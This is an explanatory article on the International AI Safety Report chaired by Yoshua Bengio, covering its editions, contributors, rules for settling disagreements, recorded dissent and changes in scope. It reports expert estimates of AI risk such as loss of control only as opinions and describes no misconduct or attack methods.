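# Belief change among contributors to the International AI Safety Report

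## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what would count as belief change among its contributors?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of publications that reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage those risks. General-purpose AI means AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the series. The European Union, the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and about 30 governments nominate experts to advise on it. The Report makes no policy recommendations.

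Some contributors to the report regard human extinction from AI as a real possibility and others regard that worry as a distraction, and several had said so in public before they joined. Many of them have since reviewed the evidence more than once, during a period when AI capabilities rose quickly. The editions alone can't show whether any of them changed their minds, because a committee can change its text while every member keeps their original opinion.

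### Origin and editions

The series originated at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the governments present issued the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable models of the time. On the second day, they agreed to support a report on the state of the science. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), the UK commissioned Bengio to lead the work, which would summarise existing research and produce no new material.

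In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post about the first edition, Bengio wrote that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, inspired the Report's design. However, government delegations approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while governments only nominate advisers to the Report.

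Three editions have appeared, each timed for an international summit on AI. The Interim Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), credits 75 experts. The UK government (2025) published the first full edition, the 2025 Report, on 29 January 2025. Bengio counts 96 experts in the foreword to that edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and the abstract posted with the document rounds this to 100. The 2026 Report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), credits over 100.

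| Edition | Published | Contributors | Who nominated the advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

These totals include both people who drafted the text and people who commented on it, so they only roughly indicate how many people shaped each edition. Bengio and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 Report names 92 authors. The country missing from the 2026 list is the United States, which had a nominee on the panel for both earlier editions.

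Between the two full editions, the team issued two shorter Key Updates. Bengio explained in the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) that the field was moving too fast for one publication a year. That update covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) dates it to 15 October 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

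### Who the contributors are

Bengio chairs the report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures for the first editions, under which the Chair decides the scope, the membership of the writing group and the final wording. The Chair also appoints the senior advisers, prominent researchers who guide the drafting and review the result. The Interim Report had 26, whom Bengio described as having "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds". By the 2026 Report, lead writers, chapter leads and core writers ranked above the wider writing group.

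The Chair does not pick the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Each government or organisation nominates one person, and the panel advises the Chair on content. In the UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*, China's member was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Canada's was its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer. Japan's member, Hiroaki Kitano, is an executive at Sony, and the American member was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Some of these people are free to say what they think about AI risk, while others hold posts in which a public opinion may be taken as government policy.

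Panel members are also expected to share and promote the Report's findings in their own countries, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which announced the Spanish member's appointment. A panel member's praise for the Report is therefore weak evidence that it persuaded that member of anything.

A secretariat handles administration, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It is based at the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), with more staff at Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio belongs to. Neither the secretariat's staff nor the outside reviewers, who include companies, civil society groups and individual academics, count as contributors. If panel members still object to a near-final draft, the Chair decides, and the objecting members may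 have their differing views printed.

### Where some of them stood at the start

The contributors wrote in the Interim Report that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major," and they kept the sentence almost unchanged in the 2025 Report. For example, some experts thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

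Contributors' public statements from around the time they joined show the range of their views. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, became a senior adviser for the 2025 Report. In May 2023 he had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Yi Zeng signed it too. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook and a senior adviser from the Interim Report onward, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

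Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and also a senior adviser from the Interim Report onward, criticized the extinction statement within days. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Narayanan, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard argued that the greatest risks come less from a technology itself than from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power.

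Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher at the French institute Inria, was also among the first senior advisers. In September 2024, during work on the 2025 Report, he published a paper with Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker challenging the assumption that bigger AI models are better. They objected to the energy such models use and to the concentration of power in the few firms able to build them.

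Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), joined for the 2025 Report. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a working paper of May 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast is sceptical about AI's economic impact, but Acemoglu's earlier paper *Harms of AI* (2021) warned of damage to workers, competition and democratic debate. Contributors therefore cannot simply be ranked from worried to unworried, since people who expect little from the technology can still expect considerable harm from the way firms use it.

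Some of these statements are better baselines than others for measuring later belief change. Acemoglu gave a number with a deadline, so a revision would be easy to spot. Russell's signature is harder to use because the letter asked for an action, and people may sign the same letter for different reasons.

### What counts as a change of belief

A belief change is a change in what a person thinks is true or likely. A contributor who comes to favour regulation after a change of government, but whose view of the risks stays the same, has changed a policy preference rather than a belief. The balance of opinion in a group can also shift without anyone changing their beliefs, because some members leave and others join.

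The definition includes changes that follow directly from new facts. Suppose someone believed in 2024 that AI would help novices make biological weapons only once models could guide them through laboratory work. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. If that person then raised their estimate of the risk, they changed a belief, even though their reasoning about how capability leads to danger stayed the same. Judging whether contributors have "come round" therefore requires knowing whether their reasoning changed or only their estimate of the risk.

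Evidence of belief change among contributors can come from a changed text, a person's own statement, or a measured change in an estimate.

Changes in the text are the easiest evidence to find, since anyone can compare two editions, but the hardest to interpret. The Interim Report and the 2025 Report carried a disclaimer that the document did not represent the views of the Chair or of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. The second Key Update and the 2026 Report softened this to "does not necessarily represent". Under either wording, the text is what the writers and the Chair judged that the evidence supported. Some changes have no bearing on belief. Bengio and colleagues left the 2025 Report's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment out of the 2026 Report because they had narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.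 That omission is not evidence that anyone now thinks bias is less serious.

Contributors' own statements are direct evidence of their beliefs, and the 2025 Report includes one that describes a change. Shortly before publication, OpenAI released test results for a model called o3. In a note added at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". His statement is dated and concerns a specific expectation, but most statements are vaguer. People also misremember what they used to think, often as closer to what they think now, so a claim to have changed one's mind carries more weight when it can be compared with an earlier statement.

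Measuring belief change between editions requires asking the same people the same question at two different times and comparing their answers. Estimates from a single date are fairly common. Paul Christiano, a senior adviser for the Interim Report, published personal estimates in April 2023, including a 22% probability of an AI takeover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing how the group answered. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Neither source shows whether the same people's views changed later. The 2026 Report also contains forecasts, but Bengio and colleagues drew them from research by the OECD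 and the Forecasting Research Institute, so they don't record what the contributors themselves expected.

### Core and secondary beliefs

Some beliefs are much easier to shift than others. The political scientist Paul Sabatier built this observation into the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s, to explain why disputes over policy can last for decades while the science underneath them advances. Core beliefs are deep values and basic positions on a subject. They change slowly, and people tend to discount evidence that threatens them. Secondary beliefs are judgements about particular facts or instruments, and people give them up more readily. (Sabatier further divided the core into general values and basic positions within one policy field.)

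One core belief about AI is that society should hold back a powerful technology until its makers have shown it to be safe. No test result can refute this belief or the opposite one, that society should let a technology spread and deal with harms as they appear. Beliefs about how long a software task an AI agent can reliably finish are secondary. The 2026 Report puts the figure at about half an hour for some coding tasks, up from under ten minutes a year before. Narayanan and Russell could both accept that figure, and a larger one the following year, without coming any closer to agreeing on how worried to be.

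In the Interim Report, the contributors attributed many of their disagreements about risk to differing expectations about how fast capabilities will advance, what steps society will take to limit the risks, and how well those steps will work. The speed of advance is a secondary question, and new evidence on it has been arriving every few months. Expectations about society's response are harder to classify. Events can prove them wrong, but they probably rest on how far a person trusts governments and companies to act sensibly, which is close to a core belief. Contributors could therefore come to agree on the pace of progress and still disagree as much as before about the danger.

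## How are disagreements between contributors settled?

Yoshua Bengio, as Chair, makes the final decision on the text, and only members of the Expert Advisory Panel may have an unresolved objection printed. The rule excludes writers and senior advisers, including Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan and most of the other contributors whose opposing views on AI risk were public before they joined.

### The rules of February 2024

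The principles and procedures that the UK government published in February 2024 have separate rules for disagreement among researchers in general and disagreement inside the project.

Under paragraph 8, which covers researchers in general, a report should state clearly where experts agree, acknowledge where and why the "wider expert community" disagrees, and present the debate objectively. The contributors' own opinions have no special standing. A writer who thinks a draft plays down some risk has to point to published work, and the argument is then about whether that work is good enough to cite. The Interim Report lists what Bengio and the writers looked for in a source, including an original contribution, fair treatment of objections, a clear account of methods and their limits, and influence among other scientists. Judging sources by their influence probably favours older views.

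When the literature can't settle a disagreement, the report describes it without naming who holds each view. For example, the 2024 report states that researchers hold different views on whether a loss of control over AI is plausible, how soon it could happen and how difficult the danger would be to reduce. It doesn't state how many researchers take each side or whether any of them helped write that sentence.

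For disagreement inside the project, the rules set out a sequence (paragraphs 24 and 31 to 33):

1. The panel meets at least twice during the work on each report, with Bengio in the chair, and comments on drafts.
2. Bengio and the secretariat try to reach consensus among the panel's members.
3. If the meetings end without consensus, Bengio makes the final decision on the substance.
4. The panel receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

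The document does not define consensus or provide for a vote. Bengio does not have to give reasons for a decision, answer a printed objection or publish the comments he received.

Only panel members can use the last step. They made up 32 of the 75 contributors to the Interim Report and 33 of the 96 contributors to the 2025 Report. Under paragraph 20, writers and senior advisers "assume shared credit" for the result. A writer or adviser who loses an argument can raise it again with Bengio, complain in public or leave.

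Bengio's powers over scope and the choice of writers (paragraph 17) may well settle more disagreements than his control over wording. An example is the 2025 Report's section on open models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist and Narayanan's co-author, led the work on this section. Kapoor had already co-authored an article in *Science* on open models. In the section, he argued for measuring marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. Another writer might have started from a different question, and the section could then have come out differently without any panel member being outvoted.

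Decisions about scope settle disagreements in a similar way. In his closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio promised that the next edition would discuss AI's effect on the environment in greater detail. The 2025 Report had a section on it, but the 2026 Report, which had a narrower scope, omitted it along with other subjects. Bengio and colleagues wrote that they chose this scope after "extensive consultation", partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. Contributors who think the omitted harms matter more than loss of control now have no text on those harms to dispute.

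### How a draft goes through review

Each edition has had more reviewers than the one before. The contributors wrote the Interim Report in about six months, and the panel commented on its scope at the start and later on the full draft. Bengio limited other input to the senior advisers and to specialists on particular sections, including a few civil society organisations. In a closing note, he explained that he had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest. He acknowledged that companies drive most advances in AI capabilities and also do research on risk, and he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition.

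| Edition | Companies named as reviewers | Civil society and research organisations named | What the contributors wrote about the panel's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | none | 4, all in the UK | helped to shape the scope, then commented on the full draft |
| 2025 Report | 14 | 19 | thanked among the experts who contributed |
| 2026 Report | 18 | 30 | "technical feedback only" |

The companies that reviewed the 2025 Report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The list for the 2026 Report adds OpenAI and no longer includes Zhipu.

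AI Forum New Zealand, an industry and research association that reviewed the 2025 Report, wrote that it was one of 80 organisations invited to contribute. Since the Report names only 33 reviewers, many of the others either sent nothing or went unnamed. The Forum set up an eight-person subcommittee because the work was confidential. Its response broadly supported the draft and asked for more attention to Māori and other indigenous peoples, data governance, and the convergence of AI with robotics. Because the drafts are confidential, outsiders studying belief change cannot compare them with the final text to see which arguments changed it.

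According to Bengio and colleagues, subject specialists reviewed early drafts of the 2026 Report's sections. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations then reviewed a consolidated draft. The writers and Bengio considered the comments and adopted them "where appropriate".

Two of the 2026 writers gave a less formal account in *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), an episode of The AI Policy Podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text. The writers had contracts with Mila rather than with the British government, and their team decided on the content, with Bengio ultimately responsible. Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, said the organisers had designed the process so that writers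 did not have to accept comments from industry or governments, though they did have to accept some from the "formal report chairs and members and advisors".

That last phrase is hard to reconcile with the 2024 rules, under which panel members only advise. If "members" includes the panel, writers could turn down a government but not the person it nominated. Casper may have meant that Bengio passed on certain panel comments as instructions, or may have been speaking loosely.

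### Changes since 2024

The UK government limited the procedures to the first two publications, the Interim Report and the 2025 Report (paragraph 15). Paragraph 14 calls for a review and an update before any further report.

The 2024 rules do not seem to have been publicly revised for the 2026 Report. The UK government page that carries them logs changes up to 4 July 2025, when planning for the 2026 Report was well under way. The only change logged after the original publication is a new list of panel members, and the page still described the option of noting dissent. The 2024 rules therefore probably stayed in force by default, although the 2026 Report's description of its process does not mention printed objections.

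By November 2025, the description of the panel had changed. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) says that the panel "provided technical feedback only", a line that the 2026 Report repeats but that does not appear in the Interim Report or the 2025 Report. The line appears next to a statement that the panel endorses no particular policy, so it may be meant to protect nominees, some of them civil servants, from seeming to commit their governments. It could also mean that the panel's role has narrowed, since panel members were free in 2024 to complain about the Report's tone or choice of subjects, and such complaints aren't obviously technical feedback.

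### Two disputes

Ireland's objection over human rights is the best-documented dispute. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member and deputy chief executive of the funding agency Research Ireland, had used the right to a printed note in the Interim Report, partly to complain that it left out human rights assessments. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (January 2025), Seoighe said that Irish experts had been particularly vocal about AI's effect on fundamental rights and that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts. He said "the team in the UK", presumably the secretariat, then dealt with the point in later versions.

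Seoighe also said that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin who had advised him, joined the core writing group, but the 2025 Report lists her as a senior adviser. She joined the project with Bengio's approval, though Seoighe didn't claim that the objection was the reason.

This account is friendly and comes from one side, but it shows a dispute ending without anyone having to change their mind, because the writers could add the subject Ireland wanted mentioned. Seoighe was also speaking for others. He called himself a conduit for Ireland's AI experts and named Leavy, Barry O'Sullivan and Alan Smeaton. A printed differing view can therefore represent a national group's position, which makes it a weaker guide to what the named person thinks.

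According to Seoighe, much of the disagreement was about how far and how quickly the risks would grow. Some people thought humans could lose control of AI fairly soon, and others thought it might be decades away. Adding a paragraph could not satisfy both groups, and Bengio had no evidence to justify overruling either, so the 2025 Report recorded that experts disagreed.

The other dispute involved a company. Casper recalled on The AI Policy Podcast that "one very prominent AI organization" disliked a paragraph in the 2026 Report's opening chapter, on capabilities, and failed to get it changed. Casper didn't name the organisation or say what the paragraph was about. The story supports the claim that companies could not dictate the text, but Casper, as one of the writers, has an interest in showing that they were independent. It also doesn't show how many company comments the writers accepted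 on their merits, as they are supposed to in a review.

There is almost no record of arguments among the writers. Clare mentioned a minor one on the podcast, about the term "evidence dilemma". The 2026 Report uses it for the choice policymakers face between acting early on thin evidence and waiting while people may come to harm. Clare joked that co-lead Carina Prunkl would be annoyed if nobody pointed out that it isn't a dilemma, and said that producing more evidence was one way to respond. This central term stayed in the executive summary despite a lead writer's reservation, which suggests that the text is a poor guide to what each writer thinks.

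### The United Nations panel's rule

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four of the other 38 members have also worked on the Report. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July. It represents "a broad consensus among its members", who serve in a personal capacity and don't have to endorse every point. The panel as a whole had full discretion over the content, whereas the Report's rules give the Chair the final decision. The UN members also affirm that they broadly agree with the findings, while the Report's disclaimer doesn't commit its contributors to anything. A member's name on the UN document is therefore some evidence of that member's beliefs, though it doesn't show which points the member would reject.

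Before the UN settled the design of its scientific panel on AI, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a stricter arrangement in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Independent experts would draft an annual report that included all credible positions on each issue. A council of 40 governments would then review the report. Any government could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. The 2024 procedures also allow dissent by footnote, but no majority can overrule Bengio.

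### Should one person decide?

The main argument for a deciding Chair is speed, and the usual comparison is with the IPCC, where 195 governments have to approve the summaries. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) noted that the whole IPCC process typically takes five to seven years, and that critics accuse the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. A five-year cycle would be too slow for AI, since the Report's contributors felt the need for two updates within a single year. Pouget and colleagues wanted independent scientists to keep producing a fast annual assessment of advanced AI, alongside a slower UN report written with governments.

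In his forewords to the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to give the scientists writing the text complete independence. Someone has to be able to refuse a government's edit, and a named Chair can do that more easily than a committee of government nominees can.

The main criticism comes from the same Carnegie Endowment paper, in which Pouget and colleagues objected that the UK had set the procedures "unilaterally" and had given the Chair full editorial control. They were concerned about legitimacy, since governments are more likely to act on findings they helped shape. Kwan Yee Ng, a member of the Report's writing group, was one of the paper's 24 authors, who stated that authorship did not imply agreement with every point. But according to the British government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the Chair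 and the panel agreed the procedures. Both accounts could be true if the UK drafted the rules and the panel then accepted them.

Few people have argued outright that the Chair's authority hides dissent. The closest published argument is for showing more disagreement. Morse and colleagues wanted every credible position included because the range of positions shows readers how uncertain the subject is. Kapoor, speaking to Ali, valued the 2025 Report mainly for finding consensus among people with "wildly different opinions", but added that setting out where experts disagree is also helpful, because those areas often need more work.

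The criticism that the rules hide dissent is only partly fair for panel members. They can publish an objection, though a member who stays silent may be satisfied, may not want to embarrass a government, or may think a footnote pointless. The criticism is much stronger for the senior advisers. If Russell thought the 2026 Report too calm about loss of control, or Narayanan thought it too alarmed, neither would have the right to say so in it, even though it lists them as advisers. Extending the right in paragraph 33 to senior advisers would add a few pages and leave Bengio's final say intact. But a prominent adviser's footnote might get more attention than the text the adviser disagreed with, and governments that asked for a shared account of the evidence might get a list of individual advisers' objections instead.

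## Which disagreements were put on record, and what became of them?

Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland is the only panel member whose objections have their own page in any edition. The page, headed "Differing views", is in the Interim Report, between the Chair's closing note and the glossary. It contains two notes, both by him. The other 31 panel members could also have added notes, but none did. Any other disagreements among contributors were either published without names or not published.

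### Seoighe's two notes

In the first note, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that Bengio and the other contributors had described the future of AI as undetermined, but he thought the language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

In the second note, Seoighe asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, from a social as well as a technical angle. He also wanted them to cover the range of regulatory approaches alongside technical solutions, and to describe human rights assessments, in which an organisation works out whose rights a system might affect before building or releasing it. He called the absence of these assessments a "significant omission".

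In his two notes, Seoighe objected to how the findings would sound and to what was missing. He didn't dispute any finding, for example by arguing that the contributors had misread a study or exaggerated the chance of a biological attack. The notes therefore reveal little about how dangerous he thought AI was, and someone who considered loss of control quite likely could have written both.

Seoighe's request about regulation fits what he had told the press before the Interim Report appeared. In an interview for Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, he promised a "broad" sweep of guidance for policymakers on future regulation, but the Interim Report did not discuss policy interventions. The UK government procedures forbid policy recommendations, but they allowed what Seoighe asked for, a description of several approaches to regulation.

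### What the later editions did about them

One passage in the 2025 Report reads almost like a reply to the first note. Under the key finding "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future", Bengio and the other contributors wrote that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path the world takes. The matching passage in the Interim Report had made the same point more briefly, stating that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

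Two smaller changes were in the same direction. The Interim Report stated in a summary heading on technical remedies that no known method gives strong assurances against harm. The 2025 key finding on the subject describes the techniques as nascent but adds that "progress is possible". The opening page also gained a sentence saying that most of the time, in most applications, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective.

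If the contributors were answering Seoighe, they did so by stressing human choice. Their account of the dangers remained at least as grim as before, and the same list of key findings includes new evidence on hacking and biological attacks.

The executive summary of the 2026 Report has no such finding. Bengio and colleagues end the introduction with the milder claim that decisions made today by developers, governments, communities and individuals will shape AI's trajectory. Bengio wrote in the foreword that working with the contributors had left him hopeful.

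The second note had more mixed results. The Interim Report had a section on disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion, and both later editions kept one under a new title. No edition had a section on education. On regulation, the 2025 Report added challenges for policymakers to its sections but still took no position on policy. In 2026 the contributors reported that a few jurisdictions were turning some risk management practices into legal requirements.

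The 2025 Report included human rights assessments, but only as one entry in a long table of risk management practices, which is far less than Seoighe had asked for. According to the entry, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to assess their impact on fundamental rights. The Act actually places this duty on certain organisations that use such systems, chiefly public bodies and providers of public services. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed human rights among the broader concerns they would leave to other assessments, including the one by the UN's scientific panel on AI.

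The UN panel did take them up. The seven domains in its July 2026 report include one on human rights, information and democracy and another that covers education, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Much of what Seoighe requested in May 2024 therefore appeared two years later in a different publication, which Bengio also co-chaired.

A later text that matches a request doesn't prove that the request caused the change, and the change in tone has other possible explanations. The Interim Report already included the point about human choice, so a writer could have expanded it unprompted. Companies and many more civil society groups commented on the 2025 draft, and some of them may have made the same complaint. The next summit, in Paris, also put more weight on AI's opportunities. In May 2024, when Bengio listed improvements for the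 next edition, he mentioned the environment and the unequal global distribution of AI's benefits, but not tone or human rights assessments.

Neither later edition lists a page of differing views in its contents. The rules also allow an objection to appear as a footnote, but the footnotes in the opening summaries contain none. Those in the 2025 Report refer to Bengio's note on OpenAI's o3 model, and those in the 2026 Report explain its scope and terms. A named objection could therefore appear only in a footnote deeper in the text. The procedures still covered the 2025 Report, so Seoighe should have had a second chance to print his complaints. He did not take a page for them, perhaps because he was satisfied or because he thought one protest was enough.

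### Disagreement without names

In each of the first two editions, the contributors described their disagreements three times. In the summary and the conclusion, they wrote that they "continue to disagree". In the introduction, they wrote more mildly that their individual views "sometimes differ", but that they shared a conviction that constructive discourse about AI was necessary.

The 2026 introduction says that contributors "differ on some points" but share the belief that constructive and transparent discourse is necessary. That sentence is adapted from a mild one in the earlier introductions, as its second half shows, and is hardly any weaker. Comparing it with the stronger "We continue to disagree" would therefore exaggerate how much the group has converged. The real change is that the summary and introduction of the 2026 Report leave out the stronger sentence, and that "we" has become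 "contributors".

That could reflect a real narrowing of differences, but it could also have more mundane causes. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl had replaced Daniel Privitera as lead writers, and the executive summary had shrunk from ten pages to three. The 2026 report still describes disagreement in the wider field. One heading in its section on future capabilities begins "Experts disagree", and the text beneath it often gives the reasons, such as different expectations about energy supply or about AI speeding up AI research.

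For most disputes, readers have to rely on phrases such as "some experts" and "broad consensus". "Some experts" means that a position exists and that the writers thought it respectable enough to report. "Broad consensus" is a stronger signal, because 32 nominated panel members could have objected in print to any such claim in the Interim Report.

A reader can't learn from either phrase who holds the view, how many people do, or how sure they are. The 2025 Report says that some experts consider loss of control within several years implausible, some consider it likely, and some see it as a modest-likelihood risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The three groups might be equal in size, or one might contain nine experts in ten. Hinton, Russell and Narayanan presumably each belong to one of these groups, but the Report doesn't specify which.

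The words for agreement are just as vague. The Interim Report uses "broad consensus", "general consensus", "broad expert agreement" and "most experts agree", but its glossary defines none of them. In IPCC assessments, by contrast, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and confidence ratings reflect the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement. A scale like that would make shifts between editions measurable. As it is, the number of contributors behind "some experts" could fall from thirty to three without any change in wording.

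News coverage had the same gap. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* covered the Interim Report and described how experts differed over large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control, but it named nobody on either side. It also did not mention Seoighe's notes, the only signed dissent available to quote.

### Kapoor's argument and the open-models dispute

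A disagreement can fade from the text when the writers adopt one side's argument as the agreed approach to the question. This happened with open models. In the Interim Report, the contributors noted that scientists were still debating the pros and cons of these models, and declined to discuss them in detail. The 2025 Report has a whole section on open models, led by Sayash Kapoor.

Kapoor illustrated the reasoning to Ali with a 2023 MIT class exercise that showed how a language model could help someone with bad intentions make a bioweapon. Wikipedia contained all the same information. Kapoor concluded that anyone judging an open model should focus on its marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds.

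In the 2025 Report, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that since the Interim Report "high-level consensus has emerged" on judging openness by marginal risk, and cited three works in support. They applied this test to two cases and got opposite results. Early studies found that people with internet access alone could obtain information about bioweapons roughly as often as people who also had a chatbot from 2023. But the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had led to a significant increase in sexual images made without consent and in child sexual abuse material.

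The section also includes the main objection to the method, the "boiling frog" scenario. If regulators compare each new model only with what is already available, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. For example, if every release raised some risk by 5% over the previous release, none would look alarming, yet the risk would double after about 14 releases. The contributors therefore wrote that companies or regulators must first set a level of risk they will tolerate, and compare marginal risk with that.

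By this point the dispute had moved to the baseline and the tolerable level of risk, since people who feared open models and people who valued them could both accept marginal risk as the measure. They had little data to argue over. The contributors acknowledged that most research did not measure the marginal risk of open models at all. "High-level" is an important qualification because the consensus covered which question to ask and left the answer open.

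This does not show that either side changed its mind. Soon after publication, Kapoor complained to Ali that over the previous couple of years the debate had drifted from evidence-based safety to speculation and existential risk. He also warned that openly disavowing safety would lead companies to take ever greater risks. His outlook apparently didn't change during the project, and the same may be true of the contributors who worried most about open models.

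The paragraph on open models in the 2026 Report's executive summary mentions their research and commercial benefits, then warns that developers can't recall them and that their safeguards are easier to remove. The 2025 summary mentioned marginal risk, but this paragraph doesn't. Kapoor was still in the writing group for the 2026 Report.

### The subjects left out in 2026

The 2026 Report has eight sections on individual risks, down from 13 in the 2025 Report. It dropped the sections on bias, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, and added one on risks to human autonomy. The six dropped sections filled about 38 of the 96 pages in the 2025 chapter on risks.

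Bengio and colleagues said they concentrated on emerging risks because policymakers find it hardest to decide when to act where scientific understanding is weakest, so an assessment is most useful there. On that reasoning, leaving out bias makes sense, because the 2025 Report had already counted biased outputs among the well-established harms and the evidence had grown since 2024.

The criterion fits the other subjects less well. In 2025 the contributors reported that researchers had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations linked to general-purpose AI, and that copyright law was unsettled. Both subjects seem uncertain enough to qualify. The 2026 Report kept its section on AI-generated scams and sexual images, even though it describes these harms as well documented. The requirement that a risk arise at the frontier of AI capabilities explains some of these choices, but scams don't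 require the most advanced models either. Practical considerations, including avoiding overlap with the UN panel, probably mattered as much as the criterion.

The cut affected some contributors' concerns more than others'. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a senior adviser to all three editions, welcomed the Interim Report in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly. She called for action on present-day harms "such as bias, disinformation and national security risks", alongside preparation for more powerful AI. Gaël Varoquaux had criticised the energy that large models use and the concentration of power in the firms that build them. The cut removed the sections on both subjects. Schaake and Varoquaux are still listed as senior advisers in 2026, and there is no public sign that either objected.

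While the Report covered both subjects, readers could compare the evidence for bias with the evidence for loss of control. Much of the public disagreement between people worried about present harms and people worried about extreme ones is about which deserve more attention. The 2026 Report has little to offer on that question because it no longer covers the first group's main subjects. The UN panel's report may offer more, since the domains Xinhua listed include environmental implications and human rights. The domain titles don't mention bias, privacy or copyright, though the human rights chapter would be a natural place for the first two.

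### Scenarios and forecasts in place of opinions

In the first two editions, contributors wrote that some experts expected AI capabilities to advance slowly, while others expected rapid or extremely rapid progress. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues replaced much of this discussion of expert disagreement with scenarios and numbers, including four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD had developed with experts.

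| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | The work of a useful assistant, with some memory and the ability to correct errors | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
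| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month, with people setting the direction | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work as good as people's or better, though most physical work still lags | DNA sequencing, which improved at a quickening rate from 2000 to 2020 |

The writers called all four scenarios plausible, attached no probabilities, and said experts had little consensus on which was most likely. The scenarios are much more concrete than "slowly" or "extremely rapidly", and a reader can check in 2030 which came closest. But they don't identify who expected what. A contributor sure of a plateau and another sure of acceleration could both have approved the table in February 2026 without putting their own forecasts on record.

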